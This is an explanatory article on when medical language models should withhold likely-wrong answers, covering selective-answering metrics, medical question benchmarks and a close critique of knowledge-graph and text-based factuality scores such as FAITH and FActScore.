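# When a medical language model should decline to answer: refusal triggered by factuality scores and by uncertainty

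## What it means for a medical model to decline to answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer medical questions well enough to pass licensing exams. They also get some questions wrong, and their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. One safeguard is abstention, in which the system withholds an answer that looks likely to be wrong and leaves the question to a doctor or a reference work. This requires a warning before the answer reaches the user, which may come from outside the model, when a claim in the answer conflicts with recorded medical knowledge, or from the model itself, when its behaviour suggests uncertainty.

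An exam question can illustrate both. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) includes one about a 57-year-old man with two months of weakness in his right arm and leg. His forearm has wasted and its reflexes are weak, while the leg is stiff and shows a Babinski sign (the big toe turns up when a doctor strokes the sole). Some relatives have had muscle or joint trouble. The question asks which of five options is most likely associated with the cause: either of two variants of immune-system genes, a mutation in the gene SOD1, a mutation in the gene SMN1, or a viral infection. The signs together point to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Mutations in SOD1 cause some inherited cases, so SOD1 is the right choice.

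Suppose a model replies that progressive weakness, wasting and an affected family suggest an inherited disease of the motor nerves, that ALS results from mutations in SMN1, and that SMN1 is therefore the answer. Most of this is sound, but SMN1 mutations cause a different disease, spinal muscular atrophy. A program that checked the claim against a medical database would find SMN1 linked to spinal muscular atrophy rather than ALS, which is one warning that the answer may be wrong. Inconsistent answers are another warning, and detecting them requires no database. If the model, asked the same question ten times, picks SMN1 five times, SOD1 four times and a virus once, the answer the user sees depends partly on chance. Either warning may be absent, because the database may have no entry on the point, and a model that has firmly learned the wrong gene may name SMN1 all ten times.

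### Abstention and its neighbours

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. This includes a plain "I don't know", a reply that lays out several views without choosing one, a cautious answer with a disclaimer, and a refusal because the request looks harmful. Work on wrong medical answers needs a narrower definition, in which the system withholds an answer because the answer may be wrong.

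The survey's framework uses three scores between 0 and 1: whether anyone could answer the question, how confident the model is in its answer, and how well the question and answer accord with human values. The system abstains fully if any score is zero, and for values in between, the designer chooses how to combine the scores. The narrower sense of declining, withholding a probable error, concerns the second score, the model's confidence.

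A safety refusal is a reply in which a system declines a request in order to keep to safety and ethical standards, which is how *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses "refusal". In medicine the typical case is a request for prescription drugs without authorisation. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (Wang, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) discusses such requests under safety, separately from whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A safety refusal can withhold an accurate answer, such as the lethal dose of a common drug. Abstention, in which a model declines because it is uncertain, can occur even when the subject is harmless. The two may look identical to the user, so a raw count of refusals reveals little about how well a model abstains when it is likely to be wrong.

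Abstention also differs from spotting an unanswerable question. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, distinguish questions that no system or person can answer, because information is missing, from questions on which a model should abstain because it would itself get them wrong. The ALS case is of the second kind, since it has a good answer that the imagined model doesn't have.

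Hedged answers are harder to classify. "Possibly SMN1, though I am not certain" expresses doubt but still gives the user the wrong gene; Wen and colleagues call such mixtures partial abstention. A disclaimer such as "please consult your doctor" is even less informative, since a model can attach it to every reply, right or wrong. When researchers classify replies by their wording, the results depend on which wordings they count as abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models abstain when they should, instructs its judging model to count "I am not sure" as an abstention but not a direct answer that lacks sufficient caveats, so a heavily caveated answer is a borderline case. A system that makes the decision outside the model avoids this difficulty because it either shows the user an answer or withholds it.

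### From score to decision

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, write the usual procedure as a short rule. The model first produces an answer ŷ to a question x. A separate component then computes a score s(x, ŷ), with higher values for more trustworthy answers, and the system compares the score with a threshold τ:

release ŷ if s(x, ŷ) ≥ τ; otherwise withhold it.

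If the score measures doubt, the system instead withholds answers with high values. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, call the rule Reject-to-Answer (RTA). They score answers with FAITH, which checks an answer's claims against a database of linked medical facts, and set the threshold by percentile so that the system withholds a fixed share of answers.

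*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three designs for declining to answer. A filter can reject a question before the model sees it, a rejector can inspect the model's output, or a single model can be trained to both predict and reject. A filter saves the computation needed to answer, but it can't respond to mistakes in the answer because it runs before the model produces one. Both warnings in the ALS example need a rejector that inspects output, since one depends on the claims in an answer and the other on a comparison of several answers.

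Zhang and colleagues point out that when the decision to decline is made outside the model, a hospital that tolerates fewer errors can raise the threshold for answering without retraining, whereas a model trained to abstain has a single answer rate. Researchers can also keep the same model and answers, change only the score, and attribute any difference in the result to the score.

### What a refusal gains and costs

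Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, and the system withholds 20 of its answers, 17 wrong and 3 right. Of the 80 answers the system releases, 72 are right. Coverage, the share of questions the system answers, is 80%. Selective accuracy, the share of released answers that are right, is 72 out of 80, or 90%. Selective risk, the share that are wrong, is 10%. In symbols, if the system answers a set A out of N questions, and e is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, coverage is |A|/N and selective risk is the sum of e over A, divided by |A|.

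The refusals that raised accuracy from 75% to 90% also withheld three correct answers. Refusing 20 questions at random would on average have removed 15 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, leaving accuracy at 75%. If the score had separated correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, all 20 refusals would have removed wrong answers, and accuracy would have risen to 75 out of 80, just under 94%.

Coverage and accuracy each mean little on their own. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first model answers 0.05% wrongly and 4.95% correctly, and the second answers 8% wrongly and 72% correctly. The second model might do as well as the first on the 5% of questions it is most confident about. A fair comparison therefore measures risk at the same coverage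 for both models, or plots risk against coverage as the threshold moves through its whole range.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones, without depending on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means perfect separation. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

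Calibration is a different property, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model that reports 90% confidence on each of 100 answers and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error summarises such gaps by grouping answers of similar confidence, comparing confidence with accuracy in each group, and averaging the differences, weighted by group size.

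Kamath and colleagues stress that selective answering generally depends only on how confidence scores rank the answers. A model that assigns 99% confidence to every correct answer and 95% to every wrong one is badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 97% separates the two perfectly. A model that assigns 75% to everything and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. Factuality scores need not be probabilities (FAITH's scale runs from −1 to 1). AUROC can be computed directly from such a score, but its calibration can't be measured without first converting it to a probability.

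### The question sets, and what counts as correct

All these measures require known correct answers. The ALS case comes from MedQA, which Jin and colleagues collected from medical board exams and mock tests for the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Its English part has 12,723 questions, 1,273 of them in the test set. Some ask for a single fact, and others describe a patient and require several steps of reasoning. Two physicians checked a sample of 100 English questions against 18 medical textbooks and found enough evidence to answer 88, an early sign that even a large body of reference text lacks some of the evidence a fact-checker needs.

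The best method that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean score of 78.4% across 61 models, including small ones. As models improve, withholding the same number of answers is more likely to discard correct ones. A system that gets 25 of 100 questions wrong can in principle withhold 20 answers without losing a correct one, but a system that gets only 5 wrong would lose at least 15 correct answers by withholding 20.

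*MedMCQA* (2022) is larger, with about 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, covering 21 subjects. The answers to its test set are not public, so researchers commonly report results on its 4,183 validation questions, as *Enhancing Retrieval Augmentation via Adversarial Collaboration* (2025) does. The models in Medmarks scored lower on it than on MedQA, with a mean of 65.6%.

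*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests how well a model reads research. It gives the model a study's abstract without the conclusion and asks, for instance, whether statins before coronary bypass surgery reduce an irregular heartbeat afterwards. The answer is yes, no or maybe, and experts labelled 1,000 of the questions. "Maybe" counts as an answer, which can be marked right or wrong. It means that the evidence is uncertain, and a model can be quite sure that the evidence is uncertain.

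*Overview of the Medical Question Answering Task at TREC 2017 LiveQA*, by Ben Abacha, Agichtein and colleagues, describes a test set of 104 medical questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. One person had pricked a finger on a needle after giving insulin to an uncle with cancer and asked whether this was dangerous. The organisers collected reference answers from trusted sources, and human assessors graded each system's reply from 1 to 4.

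In multiple choice, a correct answer is one that matches the key. Warner and colleagues found that some models chose the right option but lost the mark over formatting, so their grader accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both. The mark depends only on the choice. If a model picks the correct option, such as SOD1, for a bad reason, a factuality check of the explanation may reject an answer that the exam would accept.

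Free-text answers have no fixed answer key. Older methods counted the words that an answer shared with a reference, which fails when the two use different terms for the same thing. Warner and colleagues use other language models as judges, usually two per question set to reduce the effect of either one's bias, and note that some newer models can correct a poor reference answer. Wang and colleagues still regard review by clinicians as the gold standard. With any grader, a long answer may contain nine true claims and one dangerous one, so someone has to decide what grade counts as correct before selective accuracy is meaningful.

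In the LiveQA contest, the order of two systems also depended on whether unanswered questions were counted. Among the questions each system answered, the best run from Philips Research earned a grade of 2 or higher on 42.9%, and the winning system from Carnegie Mellon University did so on 40.4%. Over all questions, the Philips run earned that grade on 26.5% and the winner on 39.2%. These percentages imply that the Philips run answered 63 of 102 questions and the winner answered 99.

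### Where the reject option comes from

Engineers studied this trade-off long before language models existed. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow described an optimum rule for rejecting doubtful cases in pattern recognition and derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection c. If the most likely answer has probability p of being right, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so rejection has the lower penalty whenever 1 − p is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example with a rejection penalty of 0.2, where the system answers only when p exceeds 0.8 and so makes the same decision at 0.88 as at 0.96.

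The rule assumes that the system has the true value of p, but in real problems it has only an estimate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the estimates were significantly off. Many researchers have since worked on finding better substitutes for p.

Hendrickx and colleagues separate two reasons for rejecting a prediction. The case may be ambiguous, as when a patient's recorded signs fit two diseases equally well, and more training data of the same kind will not resolve it. The case may also be unlike anything in the training data. Kamath and colleagues studied this second problem in question answering. They trained a model on one set of reading questions and tested it on an even mixture of that set and unfamiliar ones, where its probabilities were overconfident. They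 then trained a small classifier to predict the model's mistakes from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. With accuracy on the answered questions held at 80%, this classifier let the system answer 56% of the questions, against 48% using the model's top probability alone. A perfect ranking of the same answers by correctness would have allowed 75%.

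That model chose its answer from a given passage, so every candidate had a probability. A modern language model writes freely and can state one medical fact in dozens of ways, so the probability of a particular sentence is a poor guide to the probability that the fact is true. Semantic entropy, an uncertainty score, addresses this by grouping repeated answers by meaning. Free text also contains claims that a checker can look up, unlike a bare class label. Zhou and colleagues tested both approaches on MedQA under the same rejection rule, with the model's uncertainty as the baseline for FAITH.

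## Scoring an answer against a medical knowledge graph

A medical knowledge graph is a database of facts that link entities such as diseases, drugs and genes. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in (SOD1, associated with, ALS). FAITH measures how well the claims in an answer fit such a graph. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o first breaks the answer into claims of the same three-part form. A matching program then looks up each claim's subject and object in the graph. A search finds the shortest chain of relations between them, and a formula turns that chain into a score for the claim. The answer's score is the average of its claim scores. Zhou and colleagues designed the method to work without a reference answer or training on past errors, so it can score a reply to a question that no expert has answered yet.

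The medical fact-checker FAITH, which does not change the answering model, shares its name with an unrelated method for training language models. *FAITH* (2026), short for "Factuality Alignment through Integrating Trustworthiness and Honestness", estimates how uncertain a model is about each training question, puts the estimate into words, and uses reinforcement learning to train the model to take it into account when answering. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) retests this training method and finds that it produces short answers.

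### Breaking the answer into claims

In Zhou and colleagues' example, one claim is that dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis, a lung disease. FAITH extracts such claims by prompting GPT-4o to list the medical entities in the answer and then state how they relate, guided by five examples written by clinicians. It repeats the request over several rounds to find claims that the first pass missed. A further prompt tells the model to reread its list critically, because an extractor can invent claims that aren't in the answer.

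Zhou and colleagues tested this step on BioRED and DDI13, two collections of biomedical text in which people had already marked the relations. Every version of the extractor did better than QuickUMLS, an older program that finds medical concepts in text. The repeated rounds mainly helped it find more claims, and the rereading for errors mainly kept false ones out. Llama 3, a free model, did slightly worse than GPT-4o, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini did almost as well as GPT-4o. The extractor therefore doesn't need an expensive model, at least for published prose about genes and drugs. An explanation of an exam answer contains reasoning about one patient, which may be harder to split into separate claims.

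The three-part form also loses information. An answer might recommend injecting 5 mg of adrenaline into the muscle for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. This is about ten times the usual adult dose, but the natural claim to extract, (adrenaline, treats, anaphylaxis), is true. A subject, a relation and an object leave no obvious place for a dose, a time limit or an exception for pregnant patients, and mistakes in these details can do as much harm as a wrong diagnosis.

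### The Unified Medical Language System

FAITH's knowledge graph is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine compiles from existing medical vocabularies. Some of these are used for patient records or billing, and others index journal articles or describe genes and drugs. Zhou and colleagues used the 2025AA edition, which has 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships between them. The National Library of Medicine's *Statistics* (2025) lists exactly 3,454,294 concepts, with about 17 million names from 190 sources.

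A concept in UMLS is a meaning, and each one has a permanent code called a concept unique identifier (CUI). "Atrial fibrillation" and the older "auricular fibrillation" share the code C0004238. Trained editors decide which names mean the same thing, and the National Library of Medicine calls this "not an exact science" in its reference manual. A single name can also belong to several concepts. "Cold" can mean a low temperature, an infection or, in capitals, chronic obstructive lung disease. A program that picks the wrong code will check a different claim from the one in the answer.

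UMLS connected vocabularies long before anyone used it to check facts. Its compilers kept what their sources contained, even when two sources recorded conflicting relationships between the same pair of concepts. The manual warns that the result is not "a single consistent view of the world".

The relationships also vary in specificity. The National Library of Medicine's *Abbreviations Used in Data Elements* lists hundreds of precise labels, such as "may treat", "contraindicated with disease" and "gene associated with disease". However, according to the manual's 2021 chapter, only about a quarter of relationships carry such a label. The rest have only a general one, such as "has a broader relationship" or "related, unspecified". A "related, unspecified" link shows that some source connected two concepts, but not how they are related.

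New editions of the UMLS come out twice a year, and one newer than the edition used in the FAITH experiments has been available since 4 May 2026 (National Library of Medicine, *UMLS 2026AA Release Available*, 2026). Anyone running such a checker would have to keep updating the graph, because a drug that reaches the market after an edition closes may be missing from it.

### Matching entities, and dropping the claims that don't match

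FAITH uses the UMLS search service to find a code for each entity in a claim, so "haemoptysis" in an answer and "Hemoptysis" in the graph (coughing up blood) get the same code. This probably helps explain why rewording has little effect on the score. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase each response ten times, and the standard deviation of FAITH's scores across the versions averaged 1.4% of their mean. For BLEU-4, which counts runs of words shared with a reference text, it averaged 91%.

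If either entity has no match, FAITH marks the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. Zhou and colleagues call this conservative because FAITH then scores only claims for which it has reliable knowledge. That description is fair if the main worry is penalizing a good answer, but the choice is lenient for a system meant to stop bad ones.

Because the overall score averages only the claims that match the graph, it doesn't show how much of an answer went unchecked. If seven of an answer's ten claims fail to match and the other three score 0.6 each, the answer scores 0.6, which is higher than an answer whose ten claims all match and score 0.5 each. A model that invents a drug also benefits, because the name matches no concept and the false claim is left out, so the score comes from the surrounding claims. If no claims match, there is no average, and the designer has to decide separately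 whether to show the user the answer.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that FAITH can't verify knowledge that is missing from the graph. The effect of such a coverage gap, where the knowledge source neither supports nor contradicts a claim, depends on what is missing. If an entity is missing, FAITH drops the claim, which does not lower the answer's score. If both entities are present and only the link between them is missing, FAITH keeps the claim but has to find an indirect path between them, so the score is low. A true statement about a new drug may therefore do no harm, while a newly discovered fact about an old drug lowers the score.

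Reporting each score with the share of claims that matched would partly solve this problem. That share is already available when FAITH calculates the average, and a hospital could disregard any score based on, say, fewer than half of the claims.

### From a path to a score

The idea of checking a fact by measuring a path goes back to Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015), in *Computational Fact Checking from Knowledge Networks*. They built a graph from the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles and proposed that a statement is likely to be true if a short path connects its subject and object. Paths through very general entities count for less, because "United States" links to so many things that a route through it is weak evidence of anything. Their score for a path is

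1 / (1 + the sum of log k over the intermediate entities),

where k is the number of facts in which an entity takes part. A direct link scores 1. The formula ignores the relation in the statement, so it can't tell "is married to" from "has never met", and Ciampaglia and colleagues noted that negation would need a more sophisticated measure of length.

Shiralkar, Flammini and colleagues (2017), in *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking*, added the claim's relation to the scoring. If the claim is that Jane is Joe's spouse, a path made of family relations is better evidence than one made of unrelated facts, so they penalized each step more when its relation had little to do with the one in the claim. FAITH's formula builds on theirs.

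FAITH uses a simpler search than both earlier methods. They look for the path with the best score, whereas FAITH takes the path with the fewest relations and scores that one. Zhou and colleagues say they don't search every path because medical graphs are large and dense. As a result, FAITH may score a two-step path through a very general concept when a three-step path through specific concepts would have been better evidence.

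Write the path as e₁, r₁, e₂, …, rₖ₋₁, eₖ, with k entities and k − 1 relations, and write r̂ for the relation in the claim. The first quantity, S, is the average similarity in meaning between the relations on the path and the one in the claim:

(1) S(p, t) = [cos(r₁, r̂) + … + cos(rₖ₋₁, r̂)] / (k − 1).

Here p is the path, t is the claim, and cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a piece of text. Embeddings are built so that texts with similar uses have similar vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

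The claim's score W divides S by a sum with one term for each relation on the path:

(2) W(p, t) = S(p, t) / [Σ exp(α·PR(eᵢ)) / u(rᵢ₋₁, r̂) + 1 / u(rₖ₋₁, r̂)], where Σ sums over the intermediate entities, i = 2 to k − 1.

PR is PageRank, which Google's founders invented to rank web pages. An entity's PageRank is the share of time someone would spend there if they moved through the graph by following random links and occasionally jumping to a random entity. Heavily connected entities therefore have high values. The constant α, which Zhou and colleagues set to 100, controls how strongly a high PageRank lowers the score.

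The other quantity, u, measures how closely two relations are associated within the graph, regardless of what their names mean. Shiralkar and colleagues count how often an edge of one kind meets an edge of another at the same entity, and put the counts in a table with one row per relation. They reduce the weight of relations that turn up everywhere, then define u as the cosine similarity of two rows. The value of u is close to 1 when two relations meet the same kinds of edges in similar proportions, and close to 0 when they share almost no neighbours. The table has no negative entries, so u can't be negative.

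For example, suppose the graph links the subject and object of a claim directly, with invented values of S = 0.9 and u = 0.8. There is no intermediate entity, so the denominator is 1/0.8, and the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Now suppose the shortest path has two steps, with S = 0.7, u = 0.5 for the first relation and u = 0.8 for the second. The middle entity has a PageRank of 0.001. With α = 100, the exponential is e^0.1, or about 1.105. The denominator is 1.105/0.5 + 1/0.8 = 3.46, and the score is 0.7/3.46, or about 0.20. If the middle entity is more generic, with a PageRank of 0.01, the exponential rises to e¹, or 2.718. The denominator becomes 6.69 and the score falls to about 0.10.

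Path length alone lowers the score a lot. Every term in the denominator is at least 1, because u is never above 1 and the exponential is never below 1. A path of two relations therefore can't score more than half of S, and a path of three can't score more than a third of it. A true claim that UMLS records in two steps will usually score well below one that it records in a single step.

The penalty for generic entities may be weaker than the example suggests. PageRanks normally add up to 1 over the whole graph, so in a graph of 3.45 million concepts the average is about 0.0000003. At α = 100, this multiplies a term by 1.00003, which is almost no penalty. An entity needs roughly 3,500 times the average PageRank to raise its term by a tenth. In Shiralkar and colleagues' version, which uses the logarithm of the number of links, an entity with only ten links already adds 2.3 to the sum before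 the division by u. If FAITH uses the normal scaling, its penalty affects only a few entities with very high PageRanks, and nearly all the difference between paths comes from their length and relations.

### Indication and contraindication

Doctors call a disease an indication for a drug if the drug is a suitable treatment, and a contraindication if the drug would be dangerous. Zhou and colleagues use these two relations to explain why FAITH needs S. Both link a drug directly to a disease, so a measure based on path length alone would give an indication and a contraindication the same score.

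Negative FAITH scores are supposed to indicate a contradiction with medical knowledge. In equation 2, u and the exponential are always positive, so the score has the same sign as S. A claim scores below zero only if the relations on the path have, on average, a negative cosine similarity to the relation in the claim. Recognising a contradiction therefore depends on the embeddings of opposite relations pointing in opposite directions.

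Embeddings generally don't distinguish opposites from synonyms, because words with opposite meanings appear in much the same sentences and embeddings reflect the sentences in which words appear. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, built a dictionary of related Turkish terms and found that embeddings can't reliably separate synonyms from antonyms, and that requiring a higher similarity often fails to separate them. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compared pairs of words inside several language models. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, the similarities for synonyms, antonyms and random pairs converged until they were nearly identical. The models did encode which words were opposites, but the researchers had to train separate probes to extract this information because cosine similarity did not show it.

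Negated sentences cause the same trouble. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this negation blindness and attributes it to embedding similarity mostly reflecting the topic. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) negated a correct reference answer and measured how similar the result was to the original. The similarity was the second highest measured, behind only that between the reference and the language model's own conclusion.

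Medical embeddings can also give high similarity scores to terms with different meanings. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) selected a model trained on medical text and still warned that it may rate "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" as highly similar. One of the methods it compared gave 0.77 to "Bladder" and "Head-and-neck", but only 0.74 to "CHF" and "Congestive heart failure", which are the same condition. If unrelated terms can score 0.77, a score below zero is unlikely.

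An answer might recommend a drug for a disease in which UMLS lists it as contraindicated, so the path between them is only one step long. If S is 0.6 and u is 0.9 (invented values), this dangerous claim scores 0.54, well above the 0.20 of the two-step claim in the earlier example. The u term does not prevent this and probably makes it worse, because "may treat" and "contraindicated with disease" both run between drugs and diseases, so they meet the same other relations and should have a high u.

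None of these works measured embeddings of UMLS relation labels, and an embedding model may do better on short medical phrases than on Turkish nouns or whole sentences. Someone could easily settle this by taking every drug-disease pair that UMLS links as a contraindication, giving FAITH the claim that the drug treats the disease, and counting the negative scores.

If the count turned out low, some repairs would leave the rest of the method unchanged. Tosun and Ezerceli trained a separate classifier to sort pairs of terms into synonyms, antonyms and terms of the same kind, with an average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 90% across the three classes. For relations, a hand-made table might be enough. UMLS has a fixed list of relation labels, and many opposites are clear from their names, such as "is finding of disease" and "is not finding of disease". An editor could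 mark these pairs once and set the score to be negative whenever one appears.

A table would not resolve disagreements within UMLS. If one source lists a drug as a treatment for a disease and another lists it as contraindicated, the graph has two one-step paths from the drug to the disease, and the shortest-path rule does not choose between them. Some of these conflicts may not be errors, because a drug can help in one stage of a disease and harm in another, and a simple link between two concepts does not include the stage.

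### Closeness and truth

Even with perfect embeddings, FAITH would measure how closely a graph connects two things and treat the result as evidence that a statement about them is true. This assumption works surprisingly well for everyday facts. Ciampaglia and colleagues tested it on film directors, the spouses of US presidents, and the capitals of US states and of countries. They scored every combination, including false ones such as "Rome is the capital of India", after deleting the direct links that would have revealed the true ones. The AUROCs for the four subjects were 0.95, 0.98, 1.00 and 0.95, according to *Correction* (Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues, 2015); the original article misprinted the third as 0.61.

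The results were weaker on harder material. For statements about people's degrees and universities, taken from the text of Wikipedia, the scores had correlations of only 0.17 and 0.09 with human judges' ratings. Shiralkar and colleagues improved on the 2015 method by taking the relation into account. Their method had an average AUROC of 0.92, against 0.87 for the 2015 method, on six sets of real-world facts, and 0.94 against 0.90 on eight sets that researchers had constructed for testing.

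Two features of these tests limit what they imply for medicine. First, each set holds the relation fixed and varies the things it joins, such as which person wrote a given book. The tests therefore don't measure whether a score can distinguish two relations between the same pair, which is needed to tell whether a drug treats a condition or is contraindicated for it. Second, many of the false statements are easy to detect because they join things that have little to do with each other, such as Rome and India. A competent medical model's mistakes are more like the wrong options in an exam, which examiners choose because they are close to the right one.

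In the ALS question from MedQA, for example, the imagined model named SMN1, the gene behind spinal muscular atrophy, as the cause. If UMLS has no direct link between SMN1 and ALS, it can still connect them in three steps: from SMN1 to spinal muscular atrophy, from there to the general category of motor neuron disease, and from that category to ALS. With an invented S of 0.45, a u of 0.4 for each relation and ordinary entities in between, the false claim scores 0.45 × 0.4/3 = 0.06.

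A score of 0.06 is far below the 0.72 of a direct link, so FAITH would rank the wrong gene below the right one, as a refusal trigger requires. But the score indicates a weak connection rather than a contradiction, and a true claim that UMLS records only through three such steps would get the same 0.06. Low scores therefore mix falsehoods with facts that the graph records poorly, such as those about rare diseases.

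Zhou and colleagues tested FAITH on two collections of health claims that people had already judged true or false, HealthFC with 750 claims and BEAR-FACT with 300. As a group, the true claims scored clearly higher than the false ones. FAITH's scores for whole answers also agreed with clinicians' ratings better than the scores from the other methods they tried. Closeness in UMLS therefore carries information about truth, even if the formula's account of contradiction is doubtful.

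FAITH's performance depends on the graph it uses. With PrimeKG and OGBL-biokg, two alternative biomedical graphs, it ranked the five language models in the same order, but its performance changed. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately damaged UMLS by deleting a random 20% of the edges, deleting a random 20% of the entities, or adding 20% of random false edges. They name deleting entities and adding false edges as the changes that made performance worse. This fits FAITH's reliance on shortest paths. When an edge is deleted, another path is often nearly as short, but deleting an entity removes all its claims from the score, and a false edge can put two unrelated concepts one step apart.

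### Averaging over the claims

The last step combines the n claims that survived matching into a score for the answer:

(3) W̄ = [W(p₁, t₁) + … + W(pₙ, tₙ)] / n.

An average weights every claim equally. Suppose one answer has nine claims that score 0.5 and a tenth that contradicts medical knowledge and scores −0.4. Its average is (4.5 − 0.4)/10 = 0.41. A second answer, with ten harmless claims that score 0.4 each, averages 0.40. A system that withholds the lower-scoring answer will withhold the harmless one and release the one with the contradiction.

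Longer answers make this worse. If the first answer contained ten more true, unremarkable statements scoring 0.5 each, its average would rise to about 0.46 even though the error remained. Language models tend to surround a recommendation with textbook background, and those statements are included in the average.

An alternative is to score an answer by its lowest-scoring claim. This reverses the order in the example, giving the first answer −0.4 and the second 0.4. But a single fault in the process can then lower the score of the whole answer, such as a claim that GPT-4o extracted wrongly, a name matched to the wrong concept or a link missing from UMLS. If each claim in a correct answer had an independent 5% chance of a misleadingly low score, about 40% of correct answers with ten claims would contain at least one, and the system would withhold many of them. A compromise would be to average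 the two or three lowest scores, or to give more weight to claims about treatment than to background.

FAITH stores each claim's score and the path behind it, so a hospital could test refusal rules on saved results without repeating the checks. A doctor can also see which claim lowered the answer's score and which UMLS link was responsible. The lowest-scoring claims often include the one that clinicians picked as the worst mistake.

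In a multiple-choice question, the claim that determines whether the answer is correct counts no more toward the average than any other claim. If the explanation in the ALS case has ten claims and the one about the gene falls from 0.72 to 0.06, the average drops by 0.066. The averages for two answers could easily differ by that much just because UMLS describes one disease in more detail than the other.

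## Other factuality scores, and how far scores agree with clinicians

The main alternative to checking an answer against a knowledge graph is checking it against ordinary text. A language model splits the answer into claims, a search program looks for relevant passages, and another model judges whether the passages support each claim. Text can include the doses, exceptions and time limits that a knowledge graph's three-part facts leave out. However, the judging model can misread a passage, whereas FAITH uses a fixed formula.

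### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for this approach. They asked language models for short biographies, split each one into atomic facts (short sentences with one piece of information each), and counted how many of these Wikipedia supported. The score of an answer y is

f(y) = (number of facts in y that the source supports) / (number of facts in y).

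A model's FActScore is the share of facts in each answer that are supported, averaged over the questions the model answers. ChatGPT scored 58% when people checked the facts. Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

The definition assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. Medicine meets them less well, because clinical studies often disagree and a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date. The score also doesn't penalize omissions, so an answer with only one obviously true statement gets 100%.

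Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it. They tested three models, and the best automatic checker for each gave an average score within 2 percentage points of the average from human checking.

*DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to questions drawn from biomedical papers, using a checker that searched the web. On 99 responses, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with human scores (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). The checker was stricter than human annotators on claims that made little sense alone, such as "This patient is not aware of the procedure," which the annotators interpreted using the surrounding text.

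### Splitting medical advice

This problem is worse in advice to patients. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) collected 300 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply to the public, and used a language model to rewrite the replies to be plainer and more sympathetic. One rewritten reply tells a patient that if the tests they want are rare or uncommon, the doctor may recommend a specialist who knows them better. FActScore's instructions split this into claims such as "The tests are rare" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist." The reply never said that the tests were rare, and the second claim omits the condition for seeing a specialist.

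Dropping a condition from a claim can also reverse the checker's verdict. If an answer tells people with kidney disease to avoid ibuprofen, but the extractor keeps only "People should avoid ibuprofen", the checker may reject sound advice. Huang and colleagues list other faults in extracted claims. Some claims describe the conversation ("I spoke to your doctor"), which no textbook can confirm. Others are commands, contain unclear pronouns, or repeat an earlier claim, which counts the same fact twice.

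MedScore gives the extractor new instructions and eight worked examples. The extractor must keep each fact's conditions, replace vague references with general descriptions, turn recommendations into statements, and leave out personal narrative. It should extract "If the tests are rare or uncommon, seeing a specialist is helpful" from the reply about tests.

Two annotators examined the claims extracted from three of the rewritten replies. They judged 28 of MedScore's 39 claims valid (72%), compared with 14 of the 75 (19%) extracted with FActScore's instructions. VeriScore, an earlier method designed to extract only verifiable claims, had the highest share of valid claims (9 of 10), but it extracted none from 44 of the 300 replies. Three replies are too few for reliable percentages, though the gap between MedScore and FActScore is large.

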